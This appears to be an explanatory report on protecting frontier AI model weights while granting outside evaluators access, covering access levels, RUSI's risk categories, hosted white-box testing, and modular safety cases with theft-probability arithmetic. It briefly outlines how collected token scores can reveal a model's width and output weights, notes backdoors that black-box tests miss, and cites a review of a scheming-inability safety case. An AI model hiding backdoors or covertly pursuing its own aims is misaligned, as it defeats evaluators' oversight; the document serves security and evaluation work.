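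The definitions of these levels are not fully settled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but explicitly puts reading the weights in AL3. It also puts the model's raw written reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues allow it in AL1. A contract that promised an evaluator "AL1 access" could therefore include or exclude that reasoning, depending on which definition it used.

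### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, which published it in May 2026. They drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists, through three online workshops and individual consultations. Google, which supported the project, is one of the companies that evaluators ask for access, so it has an interest in how serious the risks appear. However, RUSI states that the views are not necessarily Google's.

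The framework has seven categories of security risk:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence, where an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. They rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary route, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited.

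| Type of access | Rating for model theft | How a theft might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's internals | High | Copying the weights directly |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Taking weights whose safety training the thief has removed |
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Training an imitation on the answers |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Picking up traces the hardware gives off as it works |

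The framework gives no theft rating to the remaining types of access, such as system settings and training data. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access across all risks, because an attacker could plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user, but for theft alone, the ability to read the internals is worse. A developer worried only about weight theft might reasonably let an evaluator fine-tune a disposable copy on the developer's own servers but not let anyone read the files.

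RUSI's medium rating for prompts depends on a broad definition of theft that includes distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on another model's answers. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation can produce a useful imitation, but it doesn't give anyone the original weights, so it would not make a weight-security claim false. A developer that cites RUSI's ratings should check that it defines theft the same way.

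The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that they are only indicative and that some of the threats are hypothetical. A developer cannot use them to work out whether a particular evaluator has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of losing the weights. Some of the examples also fit their categories poorly. The paper files LLaMA under accidental exposure, although somebody evidently chose to post the torrent. The distinction matters because security training helps prevent accidents but does little to stop a person who wants to leak.

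For model theft, the framework recommends controls of three kinds.

| Kind of control | Examples | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Protected hardware for any access to the weights; environments that do not allow files out; watermarks in the model's output | Developer |
| Procedural | Access limited to the particular evaluation; logs that somebody reviews; rules for storing transcripts; screening of staff | Developer and evaluator |
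| Contractual | Clauses protecting intellectual property; a duty to destroy data afterwards | Developer and evaluator |

An environment that blocks exports is the most useful of these for a weight-security argument, because the developer runs it and can test it without needing permission. A watermark in the output can only help identify an imitation after it has been made. The clauses about destroying data leave the developer relying on a promise it cannot easily check, much as Meta did with LLaMA's recipients.

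### Why evaluators ask for more than prompts

Evaluators who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous ability, making the model look safer in their report than it is. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the results depend on how skilfully they choose them.

Evaluators can miss dangerous answers that a model gives only rarely. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts at a prompt, an evaluator who tries the prompt 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts. But if the model receives similar prompts a million times after release, it will give the answer about 100 times.

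Token probabilities make this much cheaper. If the answer is four tokens long and the model gives each of them a probability of 10%, the probability of the whole answer is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The evaluator can read those four probabilities in a single run. This works only for wordings the evaluator has thought of, and a model may express the same dangerous idea in thousands of ways, so the evaluator still needs to sample answers as well.

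A model may have learned something dangerous in training and later learned to refuse to talk about it. A short round of fine-tuning can bring the ability back, which gives the evaluator a better estimate of the worst the model could do. A thief with the weights could do the same thing, so a developer deciding how much to spend on protecting a model would want to know what it can do without its safeguards.

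With access to activations and gradients, researchers can run tests that prompts can't replicate. They can alter a model's internal state to see whether a hidden behaviour appears, or look for internal patterns associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods found harmful abilities that prompting had missed. They also cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger that an evaluator is very unlikely to guess.

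Evaluators have an interest in this argument, since more access makes their work easier and their reports more valuable, but the technical case does not depend on their motives. An evaluator with deeper access can still do everything it could do with prompts alone, and can run additional tests. It is still unclear how much those tests find in practice on the newest models.

### What the EU's Code asks for

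The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and to model versions without safeguards where appropriate.

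The Code does not define appropriate access precisely. It allows for best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues interpret as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability and AL3 for a step change. On this scheme, evaluators would get the deepest access to the models that thieves most want, so the developer has good reason to work out, before such a model arrives, how to give access without handing over the weights.

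Charnock and colleagues report that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which was enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat a test that had gone wrong. Protecting the weights did not require such a short period. Three more weeks of access through the same interface would have added some risk from stolen logins, but would not have created another copy of the model.

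### Inspecting a model that stays where it is

An evaluator can get white-box access without a copy of the weights if the developer runs the evaluator's tests on its own servers. The evaluator submits a request or a small program and receives only the results. For fine-tuning, the evaluator submits training data and is then allowed to query the fine-tuned model, whose weights stay on the server.

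A cap on how much data evaluators can take out can rule out research that produces large results. In a large model with 10,000 activations in each layer, stored at two bytes each, one layer's activations for a single token take up 20 kilobytes. Under RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, an evaluator could take out that layer's activations for 20 tokens an hour, or about one sentence, which would make most serious research impossible.

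The evaluator could instead send in a probe, a small program that reads the activations and returns one score per token, such as how strongly they resemble the pattern for lying. At four bytes a score, the same cap allows 100,000 tokens an hour, about the length of a novel. Returning a small summary instead of the raw data matters even more for gradients, because a full set contains one number for every weight and is therefore as large as the model.

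A developer might also relax the cap for an approved evaluation. At 100 times RAND's figure, about 27 gigabytes could leave in four weeks. That is under 3% of a one-terabyte model, but more than a quarter of a copy compressed to a tenth of that size. A developer running several evaluations at once would need to add up the data leaving through all of them, in case the evaluators, or someone who had broken into their systems, combined the pieces.

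Even legitimate results reveal something about the weights. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for each possible token. If the list has 10,000 numbers and there are 100,000 tokens, the scores cannot vary freely, because they all depend on the same 10,000 numbers. Someone who collects the full scores for slightly more than 10,000 prompts can work out the length of the list, which reveals the width of the model. With further analysis, they can recover much of the table. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others on such attacks.

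In this example, the table contains a billion weights, or 0.1% of a model with a trillion. Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access could expose more, possibly all the weights. Nobody appears to have publicly rebuilt a complete frontier model from its outputs, however. A developer can make the attack harder by returning probabilities for only a few tokens or by rounding them, though both measures make the evaluator's results a little less accurate.

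Evaluators can visit the developer for tests and records that may be too sensitive even for a restricted interface. Other industries already use supervised reading rooms, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that expire automatically. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an auditing team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Visitors who can run their own programs on the weights should count towards RAND's SL3 limit of 100 people with this access.

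Companies already share documents with outsiders under similar arrangements. METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of a risk report, and OpenAI gave METR an attestation that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. The attestation is only a statement by the company, so it gave METR much less to check than the report did.

### What evaluators lose when the weights stay put

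Having evaluators inspect a model on the developer's machines protects the developer, but the evaluators then have to trust the developer. The server might run a different model from the one the company plans to release, or a tool might return edited results. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, but recommend that leading companies start piloting the methods those levels would need.

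Handing over the weights would solve only part of this problem. An evaluator with its own copy can be sure that nobody is editing its results, but it can't tell whether the developer serves the same weights to customers. Protected hardware might help, because a chip could sign an attestation that shows the evaluator which model the developer's server is running. Charnock and colleagues warn that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

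The developer can also misuse its control over access. If it can cut off an intruder in 90 minutes, it can do the same to a critic, or retire a model before anyone has repeated an embarrassing test. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model version after newer ones replace it, so that others can check their results. A contract could require this, though a government order like the one in June might still override it.

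Some evaluators need to keep their test questions secret. A government laboratory may have classified questions about nuclear weapons that it cannot send to a company's servers, and a company that sees the questions in advance could train its model to do well on them. Los Alamos avoided the first problem by running o3 on its own classified machine, which required it to hold a copy of the weights. Giving the evaluator a copy may be justified for tests like these, but few evaluators have such tests.

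For most of the others, the loss in quality comes from things other than the missing files.

| What the evaluator wants | Does it need its own copy? | What it loses without one |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to a version without safeguards | No | Almost nothing |
| Token probabilities | No | Some precision, if the developer rounds them |
| Fine-tuning | No | Privacy, because the developer can see the training data |
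| Activations and gradients | No, if its programs can run on the server | Speed and freedom to explore, because the developer limits what leaves |
| New kinds of white-box test | Usually not | Time, while the developer reviews the code |
| Repeating a test years later | Only if the developer retires the model | Possibly the whole test |

Hosting the model for outside evaluators is considerably more secure than giving them copies of the weights. If five evaluators each hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of losing it, the chance of at least one loss is almost 5%. Hosted access avoids making those copies. The developer must then show that its interface can't release enough information to rebuild the model, which it can test at any time by hiring people to attack the interface. Providing a good interface takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues recognise as a real constraint. But a company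 that refuses evaluators deeper access purely to protect the weights should be able to explain why it can't run their tests on its own servers.

The developer's security claim still depends on the evaluator protecting its logins. A stolen evaluator login could be worse than the one used for Mythos Preview, because the evaluator may have a version of the model that never refuses. RUSI's framework recommends hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, a check of the evaluator's own security before it gets access, and a requirement that evaluators report breaches. The developer can enforce the keys and expiry dates itself, but it may hear of a breach only if the evaluator notices it.

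## A worked argument for one model with five holders

Suppose a developer gives an outside evaluator a copy of a model's weights because some of the evaluator's test questions are secret. Two clouds already run the model for customers, and a business partner runs it in its own data centre. Counting the developer, the weights now have five holders. The companies and all the probabilities in this example are invented.

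### The claim and its parts

The developer makes this top claim:

*No criminal group will obtain a usable copy of the model's weights in 2027, whether it breaks in or recruits or impersonates somebody with access.*

The word "usable" means the claim covers compressed copies and versions saved during training. The last clause extends it to theft through a bribed technician. The claim does not cover intelligence services.

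For each holder, the argument includes a sub-claim that no criminal group will obtain the weights from that holder in 2027. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a finding that would undermine such a claim.

| Holder | Scope of the sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its data centre, offices and backups | A report by hired attackers; access logs; a search for stray copies | The logs record every copy that anyone makes | A saved training version on a machine missing from the inventory |
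| Cloud A | Reserved machines with confidential computing | The developer's own log of key releases; an auditor's report | Nobody has tampered with the servers | An unfixed software flaw in the processors |
| Cloud B | Reserved machines without confidential computing | An auditor's report that Cloud B supplied | The audit covered the machines that hold the weights | A copy in a region that the auditor did not visit |
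| Partner | One cluster in the partner's data centre | The partner's own security argument; one visit by the developer | The weights stay on that cluster | A backup at a second site |
| Evaluator | One server | A completed questionnaire; a signed agreement | The evaluator's staff follow the agreement | Several researchers sharing one login |

The argument needs two further sub-claims. One is that nobody else has a copy. The other covers connections between the holders, such as a password that works at two of them or a transfer that a thief could intercept.

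Any of the defeaters in the table would damage the argument, though none is a theft. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is a method for building and checking arguments of this kind. As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains, if investigators confirm a defeater, or cannot settle whether it is real, the claim it affects loses its support, and so does every claim above it. An unlisted backup at the partner would therefore leave the top claim unsupported even if the backup were safe. The developer could restore the argument by having the partner delete the backup, or by extending the scope to the second site and finding evidence about it.

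### Linking one organisation's argument to another's

The developer can't write the whole argument itself, because Cloud B will not hand over all the details of how its data centres work. Aircraft engineers faced a related problem when they began to run many functions on shared computers, because changing one function could mean redoing the safety case for the whole system. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing a safety case into modules whose boundaries follow the division of work between organisations.

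Kelly built on the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments. Each claim is a box, called a goal, connected to the smaller goals or evidence that support it. Goals also have a context that states the conditions under which they hold, such as which machines and attackers they cover. Each module has an interface that lists the goals it supports, its evidence and context, any goals that still need support, and whatever it uses from other modules.

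The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) gives the developer three main ways to use Cloud B's argument:

- An "away goal" repeats, word for word, one goal that Cloud B has made public and supports in its own module.
- A module reference relies on Cloud B's entire argument.
- A contract module shows how one or more of Cloud B's public goals meet a goal that the developer has left open.

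A contract in this sense is a piece of argument, not a legal agreement. Kelly proposed recording it in a table. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, tried the table on an aircraft system. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that it had no place for the reasoning that connects one goal to another, and they proposed drawing the contract as a small argument instead. Cloud B's contract might contain the following.

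- Goal that needs support: no criminal group will obtain the weights from Cloud B in 2027.
- Goal that Cloud B offers: no unauthorised person can read customers' files or the memory of reserved machines.
- Reasoning: a thief has to read the weights from a file or from memory.
- Context: the regions, attackers and dates that Cloud B's goal covers.
- Justification: why Cloud B's goal is sufficient despite those limits.

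If the developer replaces Cloud B with another host, it can keep its own module unchanged and rewrite only the contract. Cloud B can also change its internal systems without affecting the developer's argument, as long as its public goal and the context still hold.

Modules can support each other. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes each part of a system by what it guarantees and what it assumes, so that engineers can assess one part without knowing how the others work. Cloud B might guarantee that outsiders can't reach the reserved machines, assuming the developer protects its own administrator accounts. The developer would have to support that assumption in its own module. The argument would be circular only if the developer's case for its accounts depended on Cloud B's guarantee.

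Modules also help with confidentiality. The GSN standard lets an organisation publish an interface without revealing the structure of the argument behind it, but the interface must include all the context relevant to each published goal. Cloud B can therefore keep the details of its controls secret, but it must disclose its exclusions.

### When the scopes differ

Exclusions can be hard to see because they may be several levels down in the argument. Fenn and colleagues give the example of a computer divided into partitions, which are meant to stop programs from communicating in unintended ways. The public goal seems to apply to every partition, but a lower-level context statement limits the evidence to two partitions, p and q, so the argument doesn't cover a program in a third. The researchers conclude that the contract has to include such lower-level limits as well as the context stated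 beside the public goal.

Cloud B's argument could have the same weakness in several places.

| What the developer needs covered | What Cloud B covers | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Every region that runs the model | Two regions | A copy in a third region |
| Criminals who bribe staff | Outsiders acting alone | A theft by a bribed technician |
| All of 2027 | The year up to 30 June | A theft in the second half of the year |
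| Everyone who can open the servers | Cloud B's employees | A theft by a repair company's engineer |

The developer made the mistake here, and Cloud B has said nothing false in any of these rows. Under the GSN standard, anyone who cites an away goal also asserts that its context is consistent with their own. A developer that cites a host's certificate without reading its limits has made that assertion without checking it.

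The contexts need not be identical. Fenn and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect an exact match between modules written by different teams. Cloud B's context may mention operating-system settings unknown to the developer, as long as Cloud B's goal still satisfies the developer's goal under all the conditions that the developer's goal covers.

The developer's and partner's arguments can be combined only if their contexts can both be true at once. Suppose the developer's argument relies on the weights never leaving the partner's cluster, while the partner's argument relies on nightly backups at another site. Each argument might be convincing alone, but together they are unsound. Kelly cites the Ariane V rocket as an example of how reusing a component with undeclared assumptions can have severe effects.

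A developer that finds a gap can ask the host to widen its goal, or it can address the gap itself. *Contract Based Justification for COTS Component*, which covers off-the-shelf software, adds "mitigation" arguments where a supplier's claims do not match the buyer's needs. Here, the developer might refuse to release the decryption key to any machine in the third region. It could also narrow its top claim to exclude that region, which takes no extra work but does not make the copy there any harder to steal.

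### Combining unequal risks

Now suppose the developer puts the chance of a theft in 2027 at 0.5% for itself, 1% for each cloud, 2% for the partner and 3% for the evaluator. The formula for LLaMA's recipients used a single probability for everyone. With unequal risks, the developer multiplies each holder's chance of keeping the weights safe:

0.995 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.927

The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 7.3%, if the holders' risks are independent. A developer whose argument covered only its own systems would report 0.5%. That figure would be correct for those systems, but the overall risk to the weights is about 15 times as high.

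The holders' risks may not be independent. Even if the developer doesn't know how they are related, it can put the total between 3% and 7.5%. The total can't be below 3%, because the evaluator's copy alone contributes that much. It would be 3% if the other holders lost the weights only in years when the evaluator did too. The upper limit is the sum of the five figures. The total would reach it if no two holders ever lost the weights in the same year, perhaps because a gang that has one copy stops looking for another.

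*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes both calculations. The "product" method gives 7.3%, and the "sum of doubts" method gives 7.5%. The sum is exact only when no two doubts can come true together, not when the doubts are independent, as the paper says. It is still the safer figure to publish, because it is an upper limit however the doubts are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a method that treats sub-claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

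A shared supplier can make the holders' risks related. If all five use the same program to load the model, criminals might compromise all of them by slipping malicious code into one update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. It caused an outage, not a theft, but it shows how many organisations a single update can reach.

Say there is a 0.4% chance of a malicious update that exposes all five copies. If each holder's figure already includes that 0.4%, the total falls from 7.3% to about 5.8%, because the five figures partly count the same event. If the holders looked only at their own systems and left the update out, the total rises to about 7.7%. This is higher than the supposed maximum of 7.5%, which was correct only if each figure included every cause of theft.

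The omission can easily occur when each organisation writes its own module. Kelly warns that one module may assume two parts of a system are independent while another describes a connection between them. He recommends examining such interactions in modules of their own, which is the purpose of the sub-claim about connections between holders.

### Removing a copy or improving the developer's security

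The developer could ask the evaluator to delete its copy and work on the developer's servers instead. It could also spend the money on its own security and halve its own risk to 0.25%.

| Arrangement | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five copies | 3% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Developer's own risk halved | 3% | 7.1% | 7.25% |
| Evaluator's copy removed | 2% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

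If the risks are independent, removing the evaluator's copy reduces the total risk by about 2.9 percentage points, while halving the developer's own risk reduces it by about 0.2 points. Even if the developer's security were perfect, the other four copies would leave a total risk of 6.8%.

The evaluator's new access would add some risk at the developer. If it raised the developer's figure from 0.5% to 0.7%, the total would be 4.6% instead of 4.4%, so removing the copy would still be much better.

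Strong dependence between the holders' losses could reverse the ranking. If the evaluator lost the weights only when a cloud or the partner lost them too, removing its copy would not reduce the overall risk. Such dependence seems unlikely for a holder whose main risk is a shared login on its own server.

The developer can also start from the total risk it will accept and divide it among the holders. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) treats the contracts between modules as limits that each party must respect for the overall risk to be acceptable. To keep the total within 2%, the developer might allow itself 0.2%, each cloud 0.3%, the partner 0.5% and the evaluator 0.7%. These add up to 2%, so the limit holds however the risks are related. The evaluator would then have to cut its risk by more than three-quarters or give up its copy.

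### Why the figures are hard to justify

The result is only as reliable as the five probabilities, and the developer has little to base them on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed theft, so there is no historical rate to use. To be 95% confident from past records alone that a type of holder has at most a 1% chance of theft a year, a developer would need about 300 years of theft-free records, added up across similar holders. Five holders would need 60 years to accumulate them, even if they were all alike and noticed every theft.

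Expert judgement is the usual substitute. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates, with language models in place of the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure, which makes it easier to check, but its estimates may still be wrong.

Small doubts also add up quickly. The same paper looked at a fragment of an argument about AI and cyberattacks. The fragment had just seven components, but the researchers needed about 99.3% confidence in each one to be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion. Verbal ratings have the same problem, and *Assurance 2.0* suggests that 15 to 25 claims rated "high" might combine to only "medium".

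Reviewers of real arguments have been reluctant to give numbers. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They rated the evidence in words such as "moderate" and "weak", and left point estimates out of their main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

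They had also struggled to establish what the argument covered, and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A probability means little until it is clear what the argument covers. The worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) was likewise too immature for confidence figures.

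The calculation is a smaller obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three published methods would take 13 to 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements. On the same assumptions, an argument with 40 elements, roughly the size of this example, would take one and a half to three hours. But these estimates allow an average of five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence, and a developer deciding what a cloud company's audit report is worth will probably need longer.

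### What the figures are still good for

A developer can be more open about its uncertainty by putting the probability inside the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this when the probability is what the writer wants to argue for. The top claim would be that the chance of a theft in 2027 is at most 10%, and the developer would state separately how confident it is in that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and adds that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. Doubts about whether the list of holders is complete would lower the developer's confidence, but the developer need not count them as thefts when estimating the chance of one.

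Rough figures can also be enough to choose between two measures. If the risks are independent, removing the evaluator's copy reduces the overall risk more than halving the developer's own risk does, as long as the evaluator's chance of losing the weights is above about 0.25%. The developer estimated that chance at 3%, so the estimate could be 12 times too high before the ranking changed. A questionnaire and a signed agreement aren't enough evidence to choose 3% over 2% or 5%, but a developer would need much better evidence than that to believe the chance is as low as 0.25%.

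Outsiders can get some of the same benefit without figures. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to ask the developer how confident it is in its top claim, or at least which parts of the argument it considers weakest. Ideally, the reviewers identify the weakest parts themselves before seeing the developer's answer.
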